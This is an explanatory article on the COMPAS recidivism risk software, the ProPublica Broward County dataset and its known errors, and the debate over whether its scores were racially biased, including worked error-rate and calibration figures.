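# COMPAS: the recidivism risk tool and its dataset in research on fair bail and sentencing decisions

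## What is COMPAS and how do courts use it?

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial risk assessment software that courts, jails, prisons and probation offices in the United States use to estimate how likely a person is to offend again. It uses a questionnaire and a set of formulas to turn facts about a person, such as age and past arrests, into scores. Northpointe, which has traded as equivant since 2017, develops and sells it. COMPAS also rates a person's needs, such as drug treatment or schooling, and much of its daily use concerns those needs.

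The tool became widely known in 2016, when the newsroom ProPublica published scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants had been labeled higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe rejected the charge of bias. Researchers have since used the Broward data in many studies of algorithmic fairness, and they often describe the score as an aid to bail or sentencing decisions. How accurate that description is depends on what the score measures, who sees it, and when.

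### Where a score enters a case

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to keep the defendant in jail until trial or release them, and on what conditions, such as bail, which is often a sum of money. The judge worries that the defendant will not come back to court or will commit an offence in the meantime. In Volusia County, Florida, for example, staff check criminal histories, interview defendants and call alleged victims of domestic violence, then write a report for the judge. Volusia County Pretrial Services' *FY2025 Pretrial Services Annual Report* (2025) records that 14,613 people came to a first appearance that year. The county scores them with the Public Safety Assessment, a competitor to COMPAS.

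After a conviction, the judge chooses a sentence of prison, jail, probation or some combination. A court can order a presentence investigation, in which a corrections officer interviews the offender and writes a report. According to the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Pre-Sentence Investigation and Report* (2022), the report is meant to give the judge and the department accurate information about the offender and the offence. Michigan added COMPAS results to these reports in stages. The department's *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) describes a pilot in Kalamazoo County that began in August 2015 and covered almost 350 reports in its first year. The two judges involved wrote that the needs results had not changed their sentences but had helped them fit the terms of probation to the person.

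That is a modest role, though a judge with a risk score may use it for more. A 2021 opinion at the Michigan Supreme Court noted that the department had generally used risk assessment for its own decisions about programmes and placement, and that extending it to the sentence itself "seems consequential". Wisconsin's highest court had already allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing, with warnings attached, in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

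A person on probation serves the sentence in the community. The probation office decides how closely to supervise them, which programmes to require and what to do about broken rules. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) suggests that offices sort their caseload with the two recidivism scales and give the full questionnaire only to people who score medium or high.

Parole is release from prison before the full term ends. A board decides whether to grant it and under what supervision. In Michigan, a separate version of the tool, COMPAS Reentry, informs both decisions, according to the 2017 manual.

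### Origins and the 2009 validation study

The statistician Tim Brennan co-founded Northpointe and worked on COMPAS from early on. The company's own documents give different years for the tool's origin: the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* gives 1998, while a later post, equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes*, gives 1996. Northpointe presents COMPAS as a "fourth-generation" instrument. Third-generation tools combine fixed facts, such as past convictions, with things that can change, such as employment. A fourth-generation tool also feeds the results into a plan for the individual case. The words "alternative sanctions" in the name also suggest a focus on decisions about where and how to supervise offenders.

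The company's best-known published test came a decade later. In *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of the Compas Risk and Needs Assessment System*, Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret (2009) examined whether people with higher scores reoffended more. They related the scores of 2,328 people at the presentence or probation-intake stage in New York to later offences using Cox models, a statistical method that accounts for how soon an event happens. They reported accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 across subgroups and three kinds of outcome, and most exceeded 0.70.

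Northpointe had an interest in the result, so tests by others are stronger evidence. The guide lists one by Farabee and colleagues, who studied 25,009 people leaving California prisons and obtained AUCs of 0.70 and 0.65. On the guide's scale, 0.65 to 0.69 is modest to moderate accuracy and 0.70 to 0.75 is moderate to strong. Neither study concerned defendants awaiting trial. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010) reports a local evaluation that researchers at Florida State University carried out for the Broward sheriff's office.

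### From questionnaire to score

The questionnaire that most research refers to has 137 items. Staff take some answers from official records and get the rest from a standardised interview or a form that the person fills in, as equivant's *Risk Needs Assessments* explains. Besides the criminal record, the questions cover friends in gangs, offences by relatives, work, money, housing and boredom.

The software groups the answers into scales. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* counts 41, including 16 that apply only to women, and an agency can choose which ones to run. Most scales describe a need and are scored by adding up points for each answer. For example, ten answers about substance abuse add up to between 10 and 20 points.

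Three scales in the guide make predictions:

- **General recidivism:** a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment.
- **Violent recidivism:** a new offence against a person.
- **Pretrial release risk:** failure to appear in court, or a new felony arrest, while on pretrial release.

Northpointe built the pretrial scale separately, using data on 2,831 felony defendants whom courts had released in Kent County, Michigan (Stanford Law School, *COMPAS PRRS-II Factsheet*, 2019). Most fairness research uses the two recidivism scales instead, even though the people in the Broward data were awaiting trial when staff scored them.

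Most of the 137 answers have no bearing on the recidivism scores. A 2018 article in *Science Advances* described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. The company, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has "six inputs only" and that the great majority of the items measure needs. Some of those six inputs are scales that combine several answers. According to the guide's summary table, the general recidivism score uses 25 items and the violent recidivism score uses 28.

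For general recidivism, the guide names the main ingredients as criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. For violent recidivism it prints a formula:

violent risk score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of non-compliance

Each w is a weight, larger where the input had a stronger relationship with new offences against people in Northpointe's data. History of non-compliance covers past failures under supervision. The minus signs mean that a person's score falls with age and with a late first arrest. Northpointe has kept the weights secret, and outsiders dispute whether the formula is complete. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, raises the possibility that the software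 first passes the two ages through undisclosed transformations, so that a year of age could affect the score more at 20 than at 50.

Age strongly affects the violent risk score. The guide describes a 51-year-old man with several past arrests for assault and other violence, which put him in the top tenth for history of violence. He was first arrested at 33 and has no record of non-compliance. His violent risk score is 3 out of 10, but it would be 8 if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision can score medium or high without any arrests for violence. The score does not take the current charge into account because Northpointe found that it did not improve the prediction of general violent recidivism.

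Race is not an input, but employment, schooling and arrest history can all differ between racial groups, so scores can too. The published formula also omits sex, which enters at the next step.

The formulas produce raw scores that have no natural meaning and run from about −2.8 to 1.9 on the general scale. To make them readable, Northpointe ranked a comparison population, called the norm group, by raw score and divided it into ten parts of roughly equal size. A new person's decile score, from 1 to 10, is the part their raw score would fall into. Scores of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In the composite norm group of 7,381 people, raw general scores up to −0.4 are low and those above 0.2 are high. By default, the software compares women with women and men with men, so a woman and a man with the same raw score can get different deciles.

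A decile is therefore a rank. An 8 means that a person's raw score is higher than about 70% of the norm group's, not that the person has an 80% chance of rearrest. The rank also depends on who is in the norm group. According to the guide, a low decile in a group of very violent offenders would not necessarily mean a low risk. Wisconsin had to choose a norm group, and its Department of Corrections' draft *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups* compared the national group with two local ones, made up of 17,593 assessments from community supervision and 3,546 from prisons. Changing the norm group can move people between medium and high risk even if their answers stay the same.

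Northpointe estimates that staff should disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, and asks them to override it and record why when they do.

### Who uses COMPAS now

Wisconsin has the fullest recent record of COMPAS use. According to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025), staff completed 29,181 COMPAS assessments between July 2024 and June 2025, and the state spent about $1.16 million on the software. Staff use the risk level to decide who gets a place in a programme, how intensive the programme is, how closely to supervise people in the community and how to respond to violations. The level refers to recidivism within three years, whereas Northpointe first built the general scale for two. Staff also use the software to prepare presentence reports, so COMPAS is still closely connected to sentencing. Yet the department's undated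 training slides, *COMPAS*, list "In/Out Decision Tool" among the things COMPAS is not.

The jail system in Washington, D.C., uses COMPAS. The D.C. Department of Corrections' *Risk and Needs Assessment and Additional Screenings* (2025), in force since March 2025, requires a case manager to complete a short risk screening within 72 hours of a person's arrival. Some people then receive longer needs assessments, with 58 or 84 items for men and 65 or 183 for women. The policy covers both pretrial detainees and sentenced people. It applies to decisions about programmes, release planning and places in halfway houses, but not to whether a detainee is released before trial.

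California uses COMPAS to assess prisoners' needs. The California Code of Regulations' *Automated Needs Assessment Tool* (2024) identifies COMPAS as the tool that helps prisons place people in rehabilitative programmes. The California Rehabilitation Oversight Board's *2024 C-ROB Annual Report* (2024) lists risk assessments and COMPAS assessments in separate tables.

In New York, the parole board receives COMPAS scores. State law requires the board to build risk and needs principles into its procedures, and a January 2025 State Assembly bill, *An Act to amend the executive law*, would amend that provision. The commissioners do not feel bound by the scores. The Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* found that they cited only the original crime in 60% of the denials it examined, and that their public safety concerns often contradicted the COMPAS score.

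The official documents from 2024 and 2025 show COMPAS being used mainly after conviction or in custody. They barely mention bail, the setting that fairness researchers most often have in mind. Counties may still use COMPAS for bail decisions, since equivant's description of its *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) mentions software modules for pretrial services as well as for jails, prisons, probation and parole.

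D.C. has moved to COMPAS-R, a shorter version of COMPAS with transparent scoring, in which each answer earns points that are added up to give the score. Wisconsin Department of Corrections rules for prisons also provide for staff to transfer unfinished assessments to COMPAS-R. equivant says it redesigned the tool because customers wanted weights they could explain. The Broward scores come from the older version, so findings about them do not necessarily apply to COMPAS-R.

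### Measuring a score's errors

Arguments about COMPAS depend on a few measures that are easy to confuse. Suppose a tool scores 100 people, and 40 of them are arrested again within two years. The tool flags 45 of the 100 as higher risk, which in studies of COMPAS usually means a score of 5 or above. Of those 45, 28 are arrested again.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as higher risk | 28 | 17 | 45 |
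| Labelled low risk | 12 | 43 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The **base rate** is the share of the whole group with a new arrest, here 40%.

The **false positive rate** is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had flagged, here 17 of 60, or 28%. The **false negative rate** is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had labelled low risk, here 12 of 40, or 30%.

The **positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest. Of the 45 people flagged, 28 had a new arrest, so the value is 28/45, or 62%. The other 17 are the numerator of both the false positive rate (28%), which divides by everyone who had no new arrest, and the share of flags that were wrong (38%), which divides by everyone flagged. Two analysts can therefore report quite different error rates from the same table.

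**Calibration** is a property of the score itself, before anyone sets a cutoff between low and higher risk. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate, whatever their group. In symbols, P(rearrest | score = s, group = g) is the same for every group g at each score s.

New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) provides figures from a study of people who entered probation in 2009. The rearrest rate rose from 9.1% at decile 1 to 64.1% at decile 10, close to the rates the agency expected at each score. In the high band it was 53.8%, so nearly half of the people with that label had no new arrest. The AUC was 0.71, which means that, given one person with a new arrest and one without, the score ranks them correctly about seven times in ten. The AUC depends only on this ranking, so a tool could double every predicted probability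 and ruin its calibration without changing its AUC.

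## What does the Broward County dataset contain?

A researcher needs to know each person's score and whether they were later arrested again to count a score's errors. No single office in Broward County published both, so ProPublica's journalists combined the two. They chose the county because it was large, used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and was in a state with strong open-records laws.

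### From the records request to the files

ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward staff assessed in 2013 and 2014. It discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial. ProPublica analysed their two recidivism scores but not their scores for failure to appear in court.

The journalists then downloaded around 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state. They matched records to scores by first name, last name and date of birth, as Florida State University researchers did in their 2010 evaluation. A misspelt name or mistyped birth date can match a defendant to someone else's record. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found 15 wrong matches, an error rate of 3.75% with a margin of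 error of 1.8 percentage points.

ProPublica also matched each score to the case that led to it by looking for an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the assessment. It left out 719 people whose case it could not find, and the 756 people with the highest ID numbers. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, could find no reason for the second exclusion, since staff had scored many of those people early enough for a two-year follow-up. The two exclusions left 10,331 people.

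Most researchers start from the next version, the two-year file (`compas-scores-two-years.csv`). It keeps only the 7,214 people who were either arrested again within two years or spent two years out of custody without a new arrest.

ProPublica filtered the file again because its statistical models also needed details of the original case. Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example for a Python library, reproduces the filters, which remove people whose dates break the 30-day rule, people with no identifiable case and people charged only with an ordinary traffic offence. The 30-day rule accounts for almost all of the 1,042 people removed at this stage, because earlier steps had already dealt with the missing cases and only two people had traffic charges. Studies that compare only Black and white defendants then leave out another 894 people, 509 of them Hispanic.

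| People | Who remains |
|---|---|
| 18,610 | Everyone with a COMPAS score from Broward in 2013 and 2014 |
| 11,757 | People assessed before trial |
| 10,331 | People with a matching case, minus the unexplained omissions |
| 7,214 | The two-year file |
| 6,172 | The two-year file after ProPublica's filters |
| 5,278 | Black defendants (3,175) and white defendants (2,103) only |

A paper that reports results on "the COMPAS dataset" may be using any of the last three rows, or a version that someone else has cut down further, such as OpenML's *compas-two-years* (2019), which has only 14 columns. Results differ slightly between versions. The positive predictive value for Black defendants is 63% in the two-year file and 65% after the filters. Researchers who want to build their own version can start from the database in ProPublica's public repository, *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*.

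The dataset also includes a file for violent recidivism, with 4,743 people, or 4,020 after filtering. According to Barenstein, this file leaves out people whose only new offences were non-violent, when it should count them as people with no new violent offence. This makes violent recidivism look more common than it was. ProPublica used a different set of 6,454 people for its main table of errors in the violence score, and did not publish that set as a ready-made file.

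### What counts as recidivism

ProPublica counted a new criminal offence that led to a jail booking and took place after the offence behind the score. It took the two-year window from Northpointe's own guide. It did not count:

- traffic tickets and some violations of municipal ordinances;
- arrests for failing to appear in court;
- later charges for something the person did before the assessment.

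For violent recidivism it used the FBI's category, which covers murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

ProPublica subtracted time behind bars because someone in jail has little chance to commit a new offence in the community. A person without a new arrest needed two full years of freedom to enter the two-year file, but people with a new arrest did not have to meet this requirement. For example, if staff scored a man in January 2014 and he then spent six months in jail, he had been free for less than two years when the records end in April 2016. He could be in the file only if police had arrested him again. Some people in the file committed the new offence while in custody for the old one. Barenstein puts these at under 2% of recidivists and estimates that removing them would lower the recidivism rate by less than one percentage point.

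The clerk's records cover only Broward County. Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet* points out that an arrest in another county does not count as recidivism, and that earlier charges from elsewhere are missing from a person's history. It is also unclear what happened to people who left Florida or died, and they may appear in the data as people who did not reoffend.

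### The columns

The two-year file has just over 50 columns. These are the ones that matter most:

| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| `sex`, `age`, `race` | Demographic details |
| `juv_fel_count`, `juv_misd_count`, `juv_other_count` | Juvenile felonies, misdemeanours and other offences |
| `priors_count` | Number of prior offences |
| `c_charge_degree`, `c_charge_desc` | Whether the original charge was a felony or misdemeanour, and its description |
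| `c_jail_in`, `c_jail_out` | Dates of entering and leaving jail |
| `decile_score`, `v_decile_score` | COMPAS scores for general and violent recidivism |
| `is_recid` | Any new offence up to the end of the records |
| `two_year_recid` | A new offence within two years, the usual target for prediction |

`is_recid` and `two_year_recid` are easy to confuse. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey with a long appendix on COMPAS, wrongly describes `is_recid` as a two-year label. In Barenstein's counts, 220 people have a new offence under `is_recid` but not under `two_year_recid`, because it came more than two years after their assessment.

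Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, found missing values in 6,395 of the 7,214 rows. Many of the gaps are harmless, since the columns that describe a new offence are blank for people who had none. But including those columns in a model's inputs reveals who reoffended, which is the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

ProPublica calculated each person's age as of April 2016 instead of the day of the assessment, so everyone appears older than they were when staff scored them. For someone assessed in January 2013, the difference is about three years. Age strongly affects the COMPAS score, so this error matters to anyone who tries to reconstruct it.

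A bigger obstacle to such a reconstruction is that the files lack much of what COMPAS uses. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists the gaps that Northpointe identified in its reply to ProPublica: the criminal involvement scale, the drug problems subscale, age at first adjudication, arrest rate, and the vocational and educational problems scale. If two people have similar data in the files but different scores, a researcher cannot tell whether COMPAS treated them differently or whether they gave different answers about drugs or work.

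The files also do not clearly mark whether a defendant was released or detained before trial, which is a serious gap for anyone studying bail. They list full names and dates of birth next to each person's criminal history, so anyone can identify the defendants. ProPublica probably did not ask the defendants for consent.

### Barenstein's correction

Barenstein, an economist, found the best-known error in the data by plotting defendants by assessment date. ProPublica's criminal records stop on 1 April 2016, so people assessed after 1 April 2014 lack two full years of follow-up and should not be in the two-year file. However, the file includes people assessed through the end of December 2014, and everyone assessed in those last nine months has a new arrest.

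The cause is the rule for entering the file, under which a person needed *either* two years of freedom *or* a new arrest. Take two people whom staff assessed in October 2014. Police arrest one of them again in January 2015, so she meets the second condition and enters the file. The other stays out of trouble, but by April 2016 he has only about 18 months of follow-up. He meets neither condition and drops out. Applied to everyone, the rule gives these counts:

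| Date of assessment | No new arrest within two years | New arrest within two years | Share with new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 April 2014 | 3,963 | 2,253 | 36.2% |
| After 1 April 2014 | 0 | 998 | 100% |
| Whole file | 3,963 | 3,251 | 45.1% |

ProPublica kept 44% more recidivists in its dataset than it should have. Barenstein could not tell whether this was a coding error or a mistake in reasoning. He corrects it by dropping everyone assessed after 1 April 2014, which leaves 6,216 people.

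Barenstein tested the result in two ways. One was a survival analysis, which can include people with short follow-up because it counts each person only for as long as the records cover them. On all 10,331 people, it gave a two-year recidivism rate of 34%, close to the corrected figure and far below 45%. Barenstein attributes the remaining gap to the different mix of people. The rule on jail time may also contribute, since it removes some people without a new arrest even from the corrected file. He therefore also tried an earlier cutoff, in mid-January 2014, before which most people without a new arrest had their two years of freedom. The rate barely changed, rising to 36.3%.

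The error changes some measures but not others, depending on who is in the denominator. The false positive rate covers only people with no new arrest. ProPublica's mistake added nobody to that group, so the rate is 1,282 out of 3,963 in both versions. The false negative rate covers only people with a new arrest. The mistake added 998 people to that group, but the rate barely changed because COMPAS had rated 62% of them medium or high, against 63% of the other recidivists.

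The positive predictive value mixes the two groups, because it divides by everyone labelled higher risk, and 623 of the extra 998 had that label. Removing them takes 623 from both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so 2,035/3,317 becomes 1,412/2,694, and the value falls from 61% to 52%. In general terms,

PPV = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here PPV is the positive predictive value, p is the base rate, FPR is the false positive rate, and TPR is the true positive rate (1 minus the false negative rate). If TPR and FPR stay fixed, PPV rises with the base rate. ProPublica's file had an inflated base rate, so COMPAS's warnings looked more reliable than they were.

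| Measure | ProPublica's two-year file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 52% |
| Share of low-risk people with no new arrest | 69% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Share of all labels that were right | 65.4% | 65.8% |

In the corrected data, nearly half of the people with a medium or high score had no new arrest within two years. The correction lowers the positive predictive value from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. It does not change the racial gap in false positive rates, on which ProPublica based its accusation.

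Both sides of the dispute missed the error. Northpointe's rebuttal and a rejoinder by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp both used ProPublica's files, so the recidivism rates they report are too high. The usual filters don't correct the error, since 45.5% of the 6,172 people who pass them are recidivists. A model trained on the file will overestimate everyone's chance of rearrest, and if the assessment date is one of its inputs, it will learn to predict that everyone assessed after April 2014 reoffends. One line of code fixes the error, but *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* found no official erratum as of 2022, and Criminal Justice Datasheets records no update to the data since 2017.

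The correction evens out the follow-up period, but two years may still be the wrong length for questions about bail. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, object that many cases close well before two years. An arrest after the case closes is not evidence of how the person behaved on pretrial release, and in practice it would require a new assessment. The label fits the two-year general recidivism scale better than it fits a bail judge's decision.

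### Arrests and offences

Even a perfectly assembled file would record arrests rather than offences. Police never learn of many offences, make no arrest for many others, and sometimes arrest the wrong person. There is good reason to think that these errors affect some groups more than others, which would bias the data as well as make it less accurate.

Drug offences are the clearest case because police find them largely by looking for them, so the number of arrests depends on where officers look and whom they stop. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for these crimes. This matters for the Broward data because the most common new charge there is possession of 20 grams of cannabis or less. Of the 2,990 people in the filtered file with any new offence on record, only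 692 had a violent one.

Many researchers have therefore preferred to test risk scores on arrests for violence, on the theory that police have less discretion there. Fogliato and colleagues examined that theory with police reports of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white. The share that ended in an arrest varied widely:

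| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Geography explains much of why white offenders were arrested at a higher rate than Black offenders. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates within each place, but when the two places are combined, the arrest rate is 15 percentage points higher for white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Differences in how agencies record crime may also contribute.

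Some of the gap remained within individual police agencies. When the researchers tried to isolate the effect of race with regression models, the size and even the direction of the effect depended on which incidents they included. They concluded that no single number could describe the bias and that nobody could correct it from these data alone.

Florida was not among the 16 states, and the study left out drug crime, so its figures cannot be used to adjust the Broward labels. But they are a reason not to assume that the labels err in one known direction. A Black defendant in Broward may have been more likely than a white one to be caught with cannabis and less likely to be arrested for an assault, and the two-year label counts both kinds of arrest.

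Measuring reoffending by arrests can make even a perfect tool look biased. Suppose two groups each have 100 people, 50 of whom reoffend, and police arrest 40 of the 50 in group A but only 25 of the 50 in group B. A tool that flags exactly the people who reoffend would have a false positive rate, measured against arrests, of 17% (10/60) in group A and 33% (25/75) in group B. Conversely, a tool that treats two groups equally in the arrest data may treat them unequally when judged by what people actually did.

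The inputs have the same problem, because `priors_count` depends on past policing. Bao and colleagues quote the legal scholar Sandra Mayson on her time as a public defender in New Orleans. Police there arrested Black men so often for trivial things that she learned little from seeing three past arrests on a Black client's record, but she suspected serious trouble when a white client had the same record. A model that gives every prior the same weight cannot make that distinction.

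### How the files record race

The race column comes from the sheriff's office, which used the categories Black, white, Hispanic, Asian and Native American. ProPublica's files add "Other" and use "African-American" and "Caucasian" in place of Black and white. Criminal Justice Datasheets could not establish whether defendants reported their own race or an official assigned it.

The dataset's race categories are crude. Hispanic is listed as a race, although the US census treated it as an ethnicity that people of any race can have, so a Black Hispanic defendant must be recorded as one or the other. There is no category for Pacific Islanders. Comparisons with other data are awkward because, in the police reports that Fogliato and colleagues used, almost all Hispanic victims count as white. After ProPublica's filters, 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants remain, which is too few to study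 either group.

Officials may also record the same person's race differently at different times. Bao and colleagues cite work by Lum and others on criminal justice records, in which officers' racial labels were inconsistent for every group except people labelled Black. They give no comparable figure for Broward. If the same pattern holds there, the Black group is fairly well defined and most errors are in who is recorded as white, Hispanic or Other. Those errors would still affect any comparison between Black and white defendants.

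## Was COMPAS biased against Black defendants?

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), ProPublica's article criticising COMPAS, opens by comparing two people arrested for petty theft. An 18-year-old Black woman and a friend tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 together, but dropped both when a woman ran after them. She had a record of four juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8. A 41-year-old white man who shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools received a 3, although he had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was serving an eight-year sentence for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

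Pairs like this are weak evidence of racial bias, because a score with an AUC of 0.7 ranks about three in ten such pairs in the wrong order, whatever the defendants' race. ProPublica based its claim of a racial pattern on a count of errors in each group and a regression.

### The error tables

ProPublica treated every score of 5 or above as "higher risk", because Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. In the two-year file, ProPublica counted:

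| | Low (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The false positive rate is 44.8% (805/1,795) for Black defendants and 23.5% (349/1,488) for white defendants. The false negative rate is 28.0% (532/1,901) for Black defendants and 47.7% (461/966) for white defendants. The more common error was therefore a predicted rearrest that did not happen for Black defendants and a missed rearrest for white defendants. Barenstein's correction to the file does not change the false positive rates.

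The violence score had a similar pattern. Its false positive rate was 38.1% for Black defendants and 18.5% for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 38.4% and 62.6%.

ProPublica also tried a stricter cutoff, counting only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk. The false positive rate fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank from 21 to 11 percentage points because far fewer people in either group had such high scores, but the ratio between the two rates grew from about two to one to about three to one.

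### Where "45 percent more likely" comes from

Black defendants in the file were younger than white defendants and tended to have longer records, and both youth and a longer record raise a COMPAS score. To allow for this, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a medium or high score instead of a low one while the other factors stay fixed. The factors were race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the person had a new arrest within two years. The last factor is unusual because it isn't yet known when staff calculate the score. ProPublica included it to compare people who went on to behave alike.

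The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477. Since e^0.477 is 1.61, a Black defendant's odds of a higher score were 61% above those of a white defendant who was the same in every other listed respect. Odds are not probabilities, and the conversion needs a starting point. ProPublica's 45% matches the model's reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no priors and no new arrest:

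- White: 1 / (1 + e^1.526) = 17.9%
- Black: 1 / (1 + e^(1.526 − 0.477)) = 25.9%

The second figure is 1.45 times the first. If both men had five priors, the same model would give 45% and 57%, making the Black man only 26% more likely to get a higher score. The famous "45% more likely" therefore applies to one kind of defendant, not the average one. The equivalent figure for the violence score was 77%.

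### Northpointe's reply

By July 2016 Northpointe had answered with a 37-page critique. Its main complaint, according to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, was that ProPublica chose error measures that ignore the two groups' different base rates. In the table above, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest.

Northpointe wanted to divide the same counts differently. A judge or probation officer sees a label and has to decide how far to trust it, without knowing who will be arrested again. The useful question for that person is how many of the defendants labelled higher risk had no new arrest:

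- Black: 805 / (805 + 1,369) = 37%
- White: 349 / (349 + 505) = 41%

By this measure, the warnings were slightly more reliable for Black defendants. Northpointe called these shares "target population errors" and ProPublica's rates "model errors". According to ProPublica, the company said model errors were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

Northpointe named two standards that COMPAS met. Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value to be equal across groups, and the two groups' values were close, at 63% and 59%. "Accuracy equity" requires equal AUCs, and Northpointe reported 0.69 for both groups.

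The AUCs are weak evidence against the charge of bias, because each one only compares members of the same group with one another. Adding two points to every Black defendant's raw score would push many more of them over the cutoff without changing their AUC. Predictive parity is more relevant. If COMPAS had inflated Black defendants' scores relative to their chance of rearrest, one would expect a lower rearrest rate among flagged Black defendants than among flagged white defendants, but the rate was slightly higher. The gap was larger among defendants labelled low risk, where 35% of the Black group and 29% of the white group had a new arrest. If anything, these labels understated the risk of rearrest for Black defendants.

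Northpointe also argued that an unbiased score naturally produces such a gap in false positive rates when two groups have different distributions of risk. Researchers soon proved a general version of this claim.

### The test by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp

In September 2016, three researchers outside the company, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, reached a similar conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Lowenkamp worked for the agency that administers the federal courts, which have their own risk tool. The researchers took their definition of bias from the professional standards for educational and psychological tests. Those standards in effect require calibration across groups.

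They used the 5,278 Black and white defendants who remain after ProPublica's filters, and a smaller file for violence. These are the shares with a new arrest:

| COMPAS category | Any arrest: white | Any arrest: Black | Violent arrest: white | Violent arrest: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% | 22% | 27% |
| High | 73% | 75% | 38% | 47% |
| Everyone | 39% | 52% | 12% | 21% |

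All these rates are too high because of the follow-up error in ProPublica's files, but they are still useful for comparing the groups. Within each category, the racial gap in new arrests of any kind is much smaller than the 13-point gap across all categories combined.

Flores and colleagues then fitted regressions that predict a new arrest from age, sex, race and the decile score. They looked for two kinds of bias. A difference in slope would mean each extra point on the scale raises the chance of arrest more for one group than for the other. A difference in intercept would mean one group has more arrests at every score. Without the score in the model, Black defendants' odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times those of white defendants of the same age and sex. Adding the score reduced the ratio to 1.09, which was not statistically different from 1. The slopes were almost identical.

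For violent arrests the ratio fell from 1.57 to 1.24, which was also not significant. This is weaker evidence of equality, because violent arrests are rare and a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. But such a difference would count against ProPublica's theory, since it would mean that Black defendants had *more* violent arrests than white defendants with the same score. The whole test also assumes that arrests accurately reflect offending, so it cannot detect bias that comes from policing.

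Flores and colleagues also attacked ProPublica's methods. They objected that the recidivism scales were meant for people on probation and parole, and that ProPublica had forced a yes-or-no prediction out of a tool with three categories. An insurer, they pointed out, puts drivers in risk classes without claiming to know which of them will crash. If a researcher must have two groups, they wrote, the accepted practice is to run the analysis twice, once with medium added to high and once with medium added to low:

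| Cutoff | FPR, white | FPR, Black | FNR, white | FNR, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium counts as higher risk | 22% | 42% | 50% | 28% |
| Only high counts | 5% | 14% | 80% | 62% |

Critics are right that the cutoff makes a large difference to the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR). But the gap between Black and white defendants remains with both cutoffs, so the objection does little to weaken ProPublica's main finding. ProPublica had also already reported a similar result for high scores alone.

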